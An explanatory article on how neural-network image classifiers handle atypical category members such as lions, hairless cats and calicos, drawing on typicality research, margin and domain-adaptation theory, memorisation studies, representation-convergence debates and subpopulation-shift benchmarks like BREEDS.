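# How Neural Networks Extend Learned Categories to Atypical Members

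## Typical and atypical members, and what it means to generalise sensibly

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers. These numbers start out random, and an automatic procedure adjusts them using labelled pictures until the network labels most examples correctly. No programmer has to define what a cat is. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* explains this geometrically. A greyscale picture of 50 by 50 pixels is a list of 2,500 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a 2,500-dimensional space. Training moves a boundary in that space until the cat pictures lie on one side of it.

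A network's training examples never include everything that people call a cat. Eventually someone shows the network a hairless cat, a three-legged cat or a lion, and it returns a label for each. Hairless and three-legged cats are atypical members, which belong to the category but differ from most other members. People who rely on the labels need to know whether networks handle such cases sensibly, and "sensibly" needs a careful definition.

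Any reading of the word "cat" includes a calico, a house cat with white, black and orange patches, so a network that labels a calico as something else has made a mistake. Whether "cat" is the right label for a lion depends on what the label is for. Merriam-Webster's *Cat* gives one sense of the word for the small domestic animal and another for any member of the same family, including lions and tigers. The label is wrong for a lion if it is used to help a pet door open for the right animals, but right if it is used to sort a zoo's records by family. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science attributes a similar thought to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that people using a category impose on it a definition that suits certain goals.

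For most networks, the people who assembled the training data decided the purpose, sometimes rather arbitrarily. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes two widely used collections of tiny images. In CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, "automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and pickup trucks belong to neither. CIFAR-10 has a "cat" class, but CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, puts the lion with the bear, leopard, tiger and wolf in a superclass (a broad category that joins several narrower ones) called "large carnivores", though Krizhevsky admits that bears are not really carnivores. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) built a deliberately distant test set for the CIFAR-10 labels, in which zebras count as "horse" and gazelles as "deer". Networks with ordinary training scored 83.5% on CIFAR-10 pictures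 and 49.4% on the distant set. Some of that drop is surely failure, but a gazelle is an antelope, so a network that did not label it "deer" would have been marked wrong for a defensible answer.

The learned category, meaning whatever the network in fact gives the label, is distinct from the category that someone intended, and can be a mistaken version of it. In *Concepts*, Shea (2024) makes the same distinction for people. Someone who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles still has a concept that refers to inflammation of the joints, so the belief is an error rather than a private definition.

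### From scores to a label

A classifier with a fixed list of labels first computes one number, a score, for each label. It then converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. For three labels the rule is

p(cat) = e^s(cat) / (e^s(cat) + e^s(dog) + e^s(truck)),

and likewise for the other two. Suppose a picture of a lion produces the scores 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and −1 for "truck". The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, and dividing each by their sum gives 71%, 26% and 4% (rounding accounts for the extra point). The classifier returns "cat", and 71% is its confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. The famous network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained on 1.2 million photographs ended in just such a step, with 1,000 labels in place of three.

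Because the probabilities always add up to one, the classifier cannot output "none of these" unless a designer adds that label, or a rule for withholding an answer when the top probability is low. The probabilities also depend only on the differences between scores, so a picture of a teapot with scores of −8, −9 and −11 would get the same 71% for "cat" as the lion did, although all its scores are far lower. A high probability means that "cat" scored higher than the other labels on the list, but the picture may still be a poor match to cats.

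Forced answers of this kind occur in the standard tests too. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 31,250 pictures from 625 of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the collection most used to train and test classifiers. For 1,345 of the pictures, a little over 4%, no label on ImageNet's list was correct, so they counted any answer as right. A further 38% showed objects from more than one class, so a classifier could answer correctly and still miss the single official label.

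Vision-language models, which handle text as well as images, are less restricted in this way. Some match a picture against written descriptions. The user can change the list of descriptions, but the model still picks the best match from it. Others answer in free text, so they can describe a lion as "a lion, one of the big cats", which covers both the household and the zoological sense of "cat". Someone must then decide which answers count as the same. Kisel and colleagues tested models with no list, with four choices, and with all 1,000 names in the prompt. Given the full list, models sometimes replied with a name that was not on it. Earlier studies had marked such replies wrong, but Kisel and colleagues used a text-comparison model to map each one to the listed name closest in meaning. For one open model, LLaVA-OneVision, that change alone raised accuracy from 43% to 53%, and removing the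 list altogether gave 62%. OpenAI's GPT-4o did better with the full list than with no list, by about five points. A bad score on a strange picture may therefore be partly due to how the tester phrased the question.

### Typicality

A view that goes back to Aristotle held that a category has a definition and that everything meeting the definition belongs to it equally. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch questioned this in the 1970s. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (Rosch, 1975), 209 students rated how well each of 50 to 60 items fitted their idea of a category such as fruit, bird or vehicle, from 1 for a very good example to 7 for a very poor one. The instructions explained that a retriever is a very "doggy dog" and a Pekinese less so, regardless of which one a person would rather own. When Rosch split the raters at random into halves, the two halves' average ratings correlated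 at 0.97 or higher in every category. A thing's typicality is how good an example of its category people judge it to be, and for common categories people share a fairly definite sense of it.

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested whether typical items share more attributes with other members of their category. They asked 400 students to list the attributes of everyday things, with a minute and a half for each. The things came from six categories of 20 items. An attribute earned one point for every item in the category that had it, so "has wheels" would earn many points among vehicles and "has a saddle" few. An item's family resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' points. These scores tracked the typicality ratings closely, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common and the five least typical had two;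 for fruit the numbers were 16 and none. Rosch and Mervis suggest that definitions seem so plausible because people think of a category's best examples when they hear its name, and those examples do have a lot in common.

That experiment used words, but Rosch and Mervis repeated it with photographs, 15 each of cars, trucks, airplanes, chairs, tables and lamps. They chose the photographs so that even the worst example clearly belonged to its category. The correlations ranged from 0.69 for lamps to 0.94 for cars. This version is the closest to an image classifier's task, and it shows that typicality varies even among clear members of a narrow category.

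Typicality is easy to confuse with two other things. One is frequency. Noba's *Categories and Concepts*, a chapter in an online psychology textbook, points out that people see rugs as often as tables and still find the table much the better example of furniture. Frequency has some effect, but shared features matter more. The other is membership itself. Hampton, in *Concepts in human adults*, reports that people rate a whale as quite typical of fish and yet seldom classify it as one, because they know that the appearance misleads. In most categories the two do go together. Hampton, in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, found that the chance of people counting an item as a member rises along a regular curve as its typicality rises, with systematic exceptions, and the whale is one of them. A system that sorted purely by resemblance to typical members would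 get most cases right and would fail on whales. (Researchers can ask models for typicality ratings of their own and compare them with people's.)

### How far people agree

Human answers are a good standard for scoring networks on clear cases, but less so on borderline ones. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) had 30 students judge category membership for 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, in two separate sessions. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and they gave the same answers both times. On moderately typical items, such as bookends as furniture, they disagreed with one another and often with their own earlier answers. According to Noba, the sessions were two weeks apart, and people changed their minds about borderline items up to 22% of the time.

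People are inconsistent about which cases are borderline. Hampton and three students asked one group yes-or-no questions like "Is a tomato a fruit?" and gave another group the extra option of saying they were not sure. They predicted that people given this option would use it for the hard cases, and would do so again when they answered the same questions two weeks later. But the two groups' answers were equally unstable. Hampton concludes that the boundary around the borderline cases is as vague as the boundary of the category itself. There is therefore no fixed list of doubtful cases for which a network's confidence should be low, and if human practice is any guide, its confidence should decrease gradually.

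Besides wavering, people hold settled views that differ from one another. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, reanalysed category judgments for eight everyday categories and found that for most of them the participants fell into subgroups. These subgroups differed in the criteria they used as well as in how generously they applied the label. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch, half of them about animals and half about American politicians. The same person gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time, but two different people agreed only about half the time. This result counts against treating a majority verdict as the one correct extension of a word. However, similarity is a much looser matter than membership,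 so the result does not mean that half the population would deny that a salmon is a fish.

Perfect agreement with people is therefore the wrong standard. It is fair to expect a network to agree that a calico is a cat. But it could reasonably give either answer on whether bookends are furniture, or on whether a lion is a cat when nobody has said what the label is for, because reasonable people give both answers too.

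### Three tests

A better standard has three parts. The first is that the network's answer should match the intended category. The tester must define what the label was meant to cover before looking at the answers, and should accept either answer in cases that definition doesn't settle. Labelling a calico "dog" is always an error, but labelling a lion "cat" is an error only if the tester specified that "cat" meant house cats.

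A sensible system should also be less confident in doubtful cases. Peterson and colleagues show how one might measure this. They collected 511,400 judgments from 2,571 people on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, about 51 judgments for each. If 40 of 51 people call a blurry animal a cat and 11 call it a dog, then 78% is a more reasonable confidence in "cat" than 99%. Networks trained on single labels did not reproduce the spread of human answers, but they came much closer after training on it. However, the pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and Peterson and colleagues chose them partly because low resolution makes people disagree. Much of the doubt is therefore about what the picture shows. A sharper photograph would not remove the doubt about bookends or lions, which is about what the word covers. A case can also be unusual without being doubtful. A clear photograph of a calico plainly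 shows a cat, so a network whose confidence dropped sharply on it would be doing badly even if "cat" were still its top answer.

The third test is that the system should not assume a member has typical features that it lacks. People's knowledge of categories is mostly knowledge of what is usually true. Dogs usually have four legs and bark, but, as Noba observes, a dog that has lost a leg or its bark is still a dog. Categories are useful largely because they support such expectations. In Shea's example, someone who recognises a bird can infer that it may fly off. That inference is wrong for a penguin, even though the label "bird" is correct. A plain classifier cannot fail this test, since it returns only a label, but whatever acts on the label can. A vision-language model can fail it on its own, by naming a dog correctly and then reporting four legs when the picture shows three.

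Atypical members of a category are easy to confuse with typical members in unusual settings. A network that fails on a hairless cat on a sofa has probably learned too narrow a category, perhaps one that depends on fur. If it fails on a tabby on a ski slope, it more likely relied on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in training without defining the category, as grass does for cows. Rosch's raters judged written names, so their ratings describe only the member, but a photograph always includes a setting too. A picture of a lion on open grassland differs from the usual cat picture in both animal and background, so if a network mislabels it, finding the cause requires changing one while holding the other fixed.

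## What theory predicts for members that training did not cover

Even if a classifier receives only facts about the animal and nothing about the background, labelled house cats and dogs do not determine what it should call a lion, as a very small example shows.

### A lion between cats and dogs

In a simple example, each animal has two numerical features, face shape (1 for catlike, −1 for doglike) and size (1 for small, −1 for large). The training set contains house cats, at (1, 1), and large dogs, at (−1, −1). A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. Any two positive weights label every training animal correctly. One standard way to choose among them is to take the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the one farthest from the nearest training examples. Here that boundary gives the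 two features equal weight, so an animal's score is its face shape plus its size. A lion has a catlike face and a large body, so it is at (1, −1) and scores exactly 0.

Recording size in units half as large doubles every size value. This changes the widest-margin rule, which then classifies the lion as a dog. If the face-shape values double instead, the rule classifies the lion as a cat.

| Units | House cat | Large dog | Lion | Widest-margin rule | Lion's score |
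|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | face + size | 0 |
| Size doubled | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) | (1, −2) | face + 2 × size | −3 (dog) |
| Face shape doubled | (2, 1) | (−2, −1) | (2, −1) | 2 × face + size | +3 (cat) |

All three classifiers have zero training error, and they would also correctly classify any number of new house cats and large dogs. In a deep network, the earlier layers turn pixels into features and the last layer weighs them, so the relative scale of "face" and "size" depends on the network's design and how training went, rather than on units of measurement that someone chose by hand.

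The calico is an easier case. Suppose a third number describes the coat, −1 for plain and 1 for patched, and every training animal was plain. The coat then does not help to separate cats from dogs, so the widest-margin rule gives it no weight, and a calico at (1, 1, 1) gets the same score as any other house cat. This result depends on the coat not varying in training. If all the training dogs had been patched and all the cats plain, the coat would have predicted the label. If the coat were also recorded on twice the scale, as −2 or 2, the rule would be face + size − 2 × coat, and the calico would score 1 + 1 − 4 = −2 and be classified as a dog.

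Ordinary training tends towards the widest margin. Gradient descent, the basic training procedure, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces a penalty for errors, called the loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a linear rule can separate the training data, gradient descent with the usual loss approaches the widest-margin direction from any starting weights. Under that loss, an example's influence on the weights shrinks exponentially as its score improves. After long training, only the examples nearest the boundary still have much influence, and they push the boundary away from themselves on both sides.

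Their theorem covers only boundaries that pass through the origin, as in the example. Training also approaches the widest-margin direction very slowly. After t steps, the loss has fallen roughly as 1/t, but the distance from that direction has fallen only as 1/log t. Other popular training procedures, such as Adam, have different biases. Lyu and Li later extended the result to a class of deep networks. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to do machine-learning research, cites their finding that margins in small image networks kept growing after training error had reached zero.

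Soudry and colleagues also proved that the weights grow without limit. As training continues, the lion's score in the second row of the table therefore keeps falling further below zero, and the classifier becomes more confident that a lion is a dog, even though the training data contained no lions.

### Many networks with the same test score

Real images allow many more possible rules than two features do. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that when each picture contains more numbers than there are pictures in the training set, infinitely many linear rules can label the training data correctly, and only some of them do well on new data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks that do equally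 well on new data from the same distribution as the training data. Developers cannot tell these networks apart by the usual test score, so which one they get is partly a matter of luck.

D'Amour and colleagues use an epidemic model as their simplest example. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. The rate is 0.2 when β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also when β = 0.4 and D = 5, so both pairs fit early case counts equally well. But when the researchers projected equally good fits like these forward, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

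D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance details of training. Their average accuracy was 75.9%, and they varied by about 0.1 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures. The researchers also tested the copies on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in varied positions and settings. Average accuracy there was only 26%, and two copies disagreed on 51% of the pictures, against about 25% for ordinary pictures of the same classes. Some of that disagreement follows from low accuracy, since there are many ways to be wrong, but the answer for an unusual picture still often depended on the seed. A larger model first trained on far more data reached 52% accuracy with 25% disagreement,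 though its copies shared that first stage of training and so had less room to differ.

When many rules fit the training data, networks tend to learn simple ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this bias gets stronger as networks get bigger. The widest-margin rule is an example of a simple rule, because it has the smallest weights that still give every training example a score of at least 1 in the right direction. But which rule is simplest depends on the units of the features. A feature with a wide spread of values needs only a small weight to separate the classes, so the simplest rule relies on it heavily. If that feature is face shape, the network classifies the lion as a cat. The feature may instead be an accident of the training pictures, in which case the network has learned a shortcut. *Artificial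 Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) mentions the well-known case of a classifier that told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can come to rely on a shortcut. Sometimes the shortcut adds information about the training labels that the intended features lack. The most accurate classifier for that data then has to use the shortcut, and retraining with another seed will not help. In other cases the intended features would have been enough, but training does not reliably lead the model to use them. They found signs of this second case in 100 language models that differed only in their seeds and were trained to rate how similar two sentences were. The models were about equally good at the task, with ratings that correlated with people's at 0.87 to 0.90. But some associated doctors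 with men and nurses with women much more strongly than others did, for example by rating "a doctor is walking" as closer to a sentence about a man. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

### A limit on the average error

Theory can still put a ceiling on how many errors a classifier will make on a new mix of cases. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result of this kind. They call the training mix the source and the new mix the target. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule of a given kind satisfies

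target error ≤ source error + ½D + 4√[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ.

- The source error is how often the rule is wrong on the training mix.
- ½D measures how far the two mixes differ in ways that matter to rules of this kind. Take any two such rules, and compare how often they disagree with each other on the source and on the target. ½D is the largest gap that any pair produces, estimated from unlabelled examples.
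- The square-root term allows for error in that estimate. It shrinks with m, the number of unlabelled examples from each mix, and grows with v, the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the rules are.
- λ is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single rule of this kind could achieve.

In the lion example, the rules "face + 2 × size" and "2 × face + size" always agree about house cats and large dogs and always disagree about lions. If the target is all lions, ½D is therefore 1, and the ceiling on error is at least 100%. If lions make up a tenth of the target and the rest is the familiar mix, ½D is 0.1. If some rule could get everything right, and ignoring the square-root term, a classifier with no source error will then be wrong on at most 10% of the target. This is a useful limit on the average error, but it allows the classifier to get every lion wrong.

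The square-root term can also be large. For linear rules on two features, v is 2, and with 10,000 unlabelled animals from each mix and δ = 0.05, the term is still about 0.26. Neural networks are much more flexible than linear rules. Freiesleben notes that as a class they have infinite VC dimension, so the standard theorems of this type give no guarantees about them. The formula is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for calculating a real network's error rate.

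### Subtypes that appear only once

Many atypical members are rare in training rather than absent. A large collection of cat pictures will probably include a hairless cat or two, and the network can either learn from them or treat them as noise. Older textbook advice was generally to ignore such examples, because a model that fits all of them may also fit chance features of the data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that following this advice reduces accuracy when a category has a long tail, meaning many rare subtypes that together make up a good share of the cases.

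In Feldman's model every category is a mixture of subtypes. The learner does not know in advance how common each one is, and for many of them it cannot guess the label well until it has seen an example. A learner memorises an example if it gets the label right after training on it but probably would not have done so otherwise. Looking only at subtypes that appear exactly once among n training examples, Feldman proved that

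expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of those examples that the learner gets wrong),

where τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Here α is the frequency of a subtype, and E is the average over possible subtype frequencies. The chance that a subtype of frequency α turns up exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. So τ₁ is the average frequency of the subtypes that turned up once, which is also the average amount that getting one of them wrong adds to the error rate.

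Suppose 50 subtypes each make up 1% of all pictures and another 5,000 each make up 0.01%. In a training set of 100 pictures, about 68 subtypes will appear exactly once, roughly 18 from the more common group and 50 from the rarer one. The formula gives τ₁ ≈ 0.0028, so a learner that ignores all 68 loses about 19 percentage points of accuracy, nearly all of it from the 18. With only one picture of each, the learner can't tell which 18 those are, so to keep the 19 points it must also memorise 50 examples that barely improve its accuracy. Feldman's own calculation used 50,000 examples from 50,000 subtypes, with the second most common half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples were the only one of their subtype, and a learner that did not fit them would lose about 7 points.

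Feldman also concludes that methods that limit memorisation, such as those that protect the privacy of people in the training data or compress a finished model, will reduce accuracy most on rare groups. But if no subtypes have frequencies near 1/n, τ₁ is negligible, and so is the loss of accuracy. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) states that it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets.

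Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the idea on real pictures. Retraining a network without each picture in turn would have taken millions of training runs, so they trained 2,000 networks on random 70% portions of ImageNet and, for each picture, compared the networks trained on it with those that were not. For about 32% of the training pictures, training on the picture raised the chance of labelling it correctly by at least 0.3. Removing all of those pictures lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. They also found 1,641 pairs in which one memorised training picture clearly improved accuracy on one test picture of the same class. In most pairs, the two pictures looked alike. Of the 1,462 test pictures in these pairs, 1,298 were paired with only one training picture.

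This supports Feldman's mechanism, but the effect is modest. The memorised pictures contributed only 0.8 points more than random ones, and the affected test pictures made up less than 3% of the test set. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a network can also benefit by combining features from rare examples it has memorised.

None of this applies when training leaves out a subtype completely. In that case, the best possible learner in Feldman's model gives whichever label its prior assumptions make most likely. Any theoretical reason to expect the lion to be labeled correctly must therefore come from those assumptions.

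### The case that the world supplies the categories

A boundary can run almost anywhere through an empty region without causing errors. Yudkowsky (2008) points out in *Neural Categories* that every network design assumes something about how features go together in the world. In one simple design, observed features activate a central unit for the category, which then predicts the unobserved ones. This works well for cats and dogs because they form separate clusters, with very few animals halfway between. It works less well for exceptions inside a cluster. In Yudkowsky's example of imaginary factory objects that usually glow in the dark, a person who sorts them this way would probably not notice if the sea-blue ones never glowed.

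John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis extends this to learners in general. It holds that the world contains a limited set of useful summaries, and that very different minds and machines will find the same ones. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which this should happen. A natural latent is a hidden variable that can be worked out even when some parts of a thing are missing and that, once known, leaves the parts with no further information about one another. An animal's species is close to a natural latent. Someone who knows that an animal is a cat learns little more about its tail from its ears, and either part is enough to identify it as a cat. A system has reason to track such variables if it has limited room for information, because they are the most compact summary that still connects the parts, or if its inputs may be incomplete. If two systems both track them,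 each one's concepts translate into the other's. This suggests that a system that has learned the category "cat" will also recognise three-legged and hairless cats, since their remaining features are enough to identify the species.

Huh and colleagues offer evidence that something like this happens in neural networks. A network turns each picture into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and similar pictures get similar lists. Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models by counting how many of each picture's nearest neighbours in one model were also its nearest neighbours in another. Models that did well on a wide range of tasks had more neighbours in common with one another than weak models did. The researchers also compared language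 models' representations of captions with vision models' representations of the pictures described. The language models had not been trained on images, but the better they were at predicting text, the more closely their representations matched those of the vision models.

Huh and colleagues propose several reasons that bear on the lion example. A network that only has to separate cats from dogs can rely on size. One that must also tell lions from tigers, match photographs to captions and recognise animals from partial views has fewer ways to succeed, so each added task rules out some of the arbitrary choices in the table above. Larger networks are more likely to be able to reach a good solution, and simplicity bias then steers them towards similar ones. The paper also gives a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every picture or sentence preserves all the information about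 the event behind it. In that world, networks that learn which observations tend to occur together arrive at the same similarities whether they learn from pictures or from text. In a small test with colours, similarities computed from pixels and from text gave roughly the same arrangement, close to the one people perceive.

On this view, a capable general model should place a lion near a tiger, and both nearer to a house cat than to a dog, because anatomy, behaviour and ancestry all support that grouping. That would be an improvement on the toy classifier. But Huh and colleagues limit the argument to systems that must do many things well, and accept that a special-purpose system may keep its shortcuts. They also point out that the highest agreement between language and vision models was only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Chance agreement would be 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,001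 pictures, so the models agreed well above chance but still differed a great deal.

In several 2026 papers, researchers tested how much of the convergence is real. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks share no real structure. Larger networks often represent each item with a longer list of numbers, which raises the measured similarity by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks of 12 layers give 144 comparisons and two of 48 give 2,304, which makes a high score by chance more likely. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which items belonged together and counting only the similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. After this correction,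 the trend towards agreement on the overall arrangement of items largely disappeared. The networks still agreed on which items are near each other, but not on how near they are.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. By one measure of overall arrangement, untrained models were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so part of the resemblance must come from shared design. Gröger and colleagues found this measure, among others, to be inflated, so the result is weaker evidence against the finding about neighbours.

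The correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting for the choice of the best-matching layers can by itself remove the trend, and conclude that overall convergence is still an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) says the contrast between the measures is hard to interpret because they differ in what they compare as well as in whether they are local or global. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but finds no consensus on what models converge to. Two philosophical papers, *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), object to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations.

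The dispute matters a lot for atypical members. Agreement about near neighbours helps with a calico, which has many house cats close by. But a network trained on house cats and dogs has no training examples close to a lion, so its answer depends on comparing longer distances, where the evidence for agreement is weakest.

Even if networks converged completely on the same natural categories, the training labels could fit more than one of them. House cats form a natural cluster, and so does the whole cat family. A network could represent both perfectly, and labels on house cats and dogs would fit either. The natural abstraction hypothesis, if true, rules out odd meanings of "cat" such as "small or plain-coated", but it does not determine whether the label covers only house cats or the whole family.

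### What only labelled examples can settle

Studying unlabeled examples of members that training did not cover, such as lions, is not enough in general to work out their correct labels. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. One of their examples has twelve points on a line, alternating between the source (the training data) and the target (the cases it did not cover). Every source point has the label 0 and every target point has the label 1. The two sets look alike and no point has conflicting labels, yet a simple cut-off rule that fits the source is wrong on all or nearly all of the target. They also proved that, without labels from the target, no algorithm can guarantee success merely because the inputs are similar, or merely because some simple rule would work on both sets, even if each input has the same correct label in both.

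The lion example shows why this is so for a simple rule. The rule "2 × face + size" classifies every animal correctly if "cat" means the whole family, while "face + 2 × size" does so if "cat" means only house cats and "dog" stands for everything else. The labelled cats and dogs and the unlabelled lions are the same in both cases, so any method must give the same answer about the lions in both and be wrong in one. Freiesleben makes the related point that training aims at an ideal classifier whose answers the training data define only for inputs that have some chance of occurring in that data.

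A single labelled lion removes the ambiguity. If the label is "cat", the widest-margin rule in all three rows of the table becomes face shape alone, and a tiger with the same two features is also classified as a cat. If the label is "dog", the rule becomes size alone. Theory does not predict how often real networks classify such cases correctly without the extra example, because that depends on which features they have learned and at what scale. Experimenters can measure this by removing a subtype, such as zebras, from the training set and then testing the network on it.

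## Experiments that hold out whole subtypes

### How the spread of examples shapes a category

The categories infants form can depend heavily on the examples they see. In 1993, psychologists showed photographs of cats to some three- to four-month-olds and photographs of dogs to others, then showed each infant a new cat beside a new dog. Infants tend to look longer at things that seem new to them. Those who had seen cats looked longer at the dog, so they had apparently formed a category of cats that excluded dogs. Those who had seen dogs did not look longer at the cat, which suggests that their category of dogs included cats. In *The Role of Bottom-Up Processing in Perceptual Categorization*, French, Mareschal and colleagues (2004) traced this asymmetry to the photographs.

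French and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, and gave it no labels. The input was ten measurements of each animal, such as leg length, ear length and the distance between the eyes, which the network had to pass through eight internal units. A large error on a new animal means that it differs from the training animals, and the researchers treated such an error as the counterpart of an infant's long look. The dogs in the 1993 photographs varied more than the cats. Most of the cats' measurements fell inside the dogs' range, but most of the dogs' fell outside the cats' range. The network showed the same asymmetry as the infants.

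If this explanation is right, different photographs should reverse the effect. French and colleagues chose 18 dogs of similar breeds and 18 cats of very different ones, so that the cats' range of features now included the dogs' range. Networks trained on these cats reproduced new dogs as accurately as new cats, while networks trained on the dogs did much worse on cats. A new group of 24 infants showed the same pattern. They spent 73% of their looking time on the new cat after seeing dogs, but only 56% on the new dog after seeing cats, which is not reliably different from an even split.

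In a third set of photographs, the two ranges barely overlapped, although the dogs still varied more than the cats. The asymmetry disappeared in both networks and infants, with infants looking at the unfamiliar kind of animal 61% of the time after seeing cats and 63% after seeing dogs. The asymmetry therefore depends on one range containing the other, not just on a difference in variety. Adults sorted both new sets of photographs into cats and dogs almost perfectly, so the pictures were not misleading.

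These experiments were small, with 12 infants in each group, and each learner saw only one kind of animal. A classifier that learns cats and dogs together has examples on both sides of its boundary, so it would be less likely to count dogs as cats. But the effect could still matter for animals that neither set of examples covers. A network trained on varied cats is more likely to accept both unfamiliar cats and things that are not cats. French and colleagues mention earlier studies in which infants who had seen house cats formed a category that excluded tigers, which is one defensible way to treat lions as well.

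### Training on some breeds and testing on others

Image classifiers allow a larger version of this test. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) took classifiers trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes and tested them on classes found only in the larger ImageNet-22K. All the classes belonged to 25 broad types, such as "bird". The classifiers were noticeably less accurate on the unseen subtypes. In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) developed a general method for building such tests from the original 1,000 classes alone. *Creating BREEDS subpopulation shift benchmarks*, a guide to their software, gives the example of training a network to tell Egyptian and tabby cats from Labradors and golden retrievers, then testing whether it can tell Persian and alley cats from mastiffs and poodles.

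Santurkar and colleagues based their superclasses on WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy and includes every ImageNet class. WordNet groups umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings", though they look nothing alike, and its "dog" branch is 25 times as large as its "cat" branch. The researchers therefore rearranged the hierarchy by hand so that the members of a group look alike and groups at the same level are about equally broad. A program then takes all the groups at one level as superclasses, randomly draws the same number of ImageNet classes from each, and assigns half of them to training and half to testing. The network is trained only on the superclass labels, so a picture of a bloodhound is labeled "dog".

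One of the four resulting tasks, Living-17, has 17 superclasses of animals. For "domestic cat", the network trains on pictures of tiger cats (striped house cats) and Egyptian cats, and is tested on Persians and Siamese. For "dog", it trains on bloodhounds and Pekinese, and is tested on Great Pyrenees and papillons.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for ResNet-50, the standard classifier that D'Amour and colleagues also used.

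| Task | Subtypes per superclass | Seen subtypes | Unseen subtypes | Unseen, after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 (broad groups such as "mammal") | 20 | 91.5 | 62.5 | 79.3 |
| Entity-30 (narrower groups such as "insect") | 8 | 89.3 | 51.2 | 77.6 |
| Living-17 | 4 | 92.4 | 58.2 | 86.0 |
| Non-living-26 (objects such as "ball") | 4 | 88.1 | 41.8 | 76.6 |

Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time on Living-17, so the network carried over a good deal of what it had learned to new breeds. But its error rate rose from about 8% on the breeds it had seen to 42% on the new ones. The drop in accuracy varied widely between superclasses, so the average only roughly indicates the result for cats. The drop also depended on how closely the unseen subtypes were related to the seen ones, and it was much larger when Santurkar and colleagues deliberately put distant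 relatives on opposite sides of the split.

Some of the errors are defensible. In Entity-30, the network learns "fruit" from strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and Granny Smith apples, and the test for "fruit" includes corn and acorns. "Vegetable" is also a label, so a network that labels an ear of corn "vegetable" is marked wrong for an answer many people would give. In Non-living-26, the network learns "timepiece" from digital watches and stopwatches and is tested on parking meters. The cat and dog superclasses don't have this problem.

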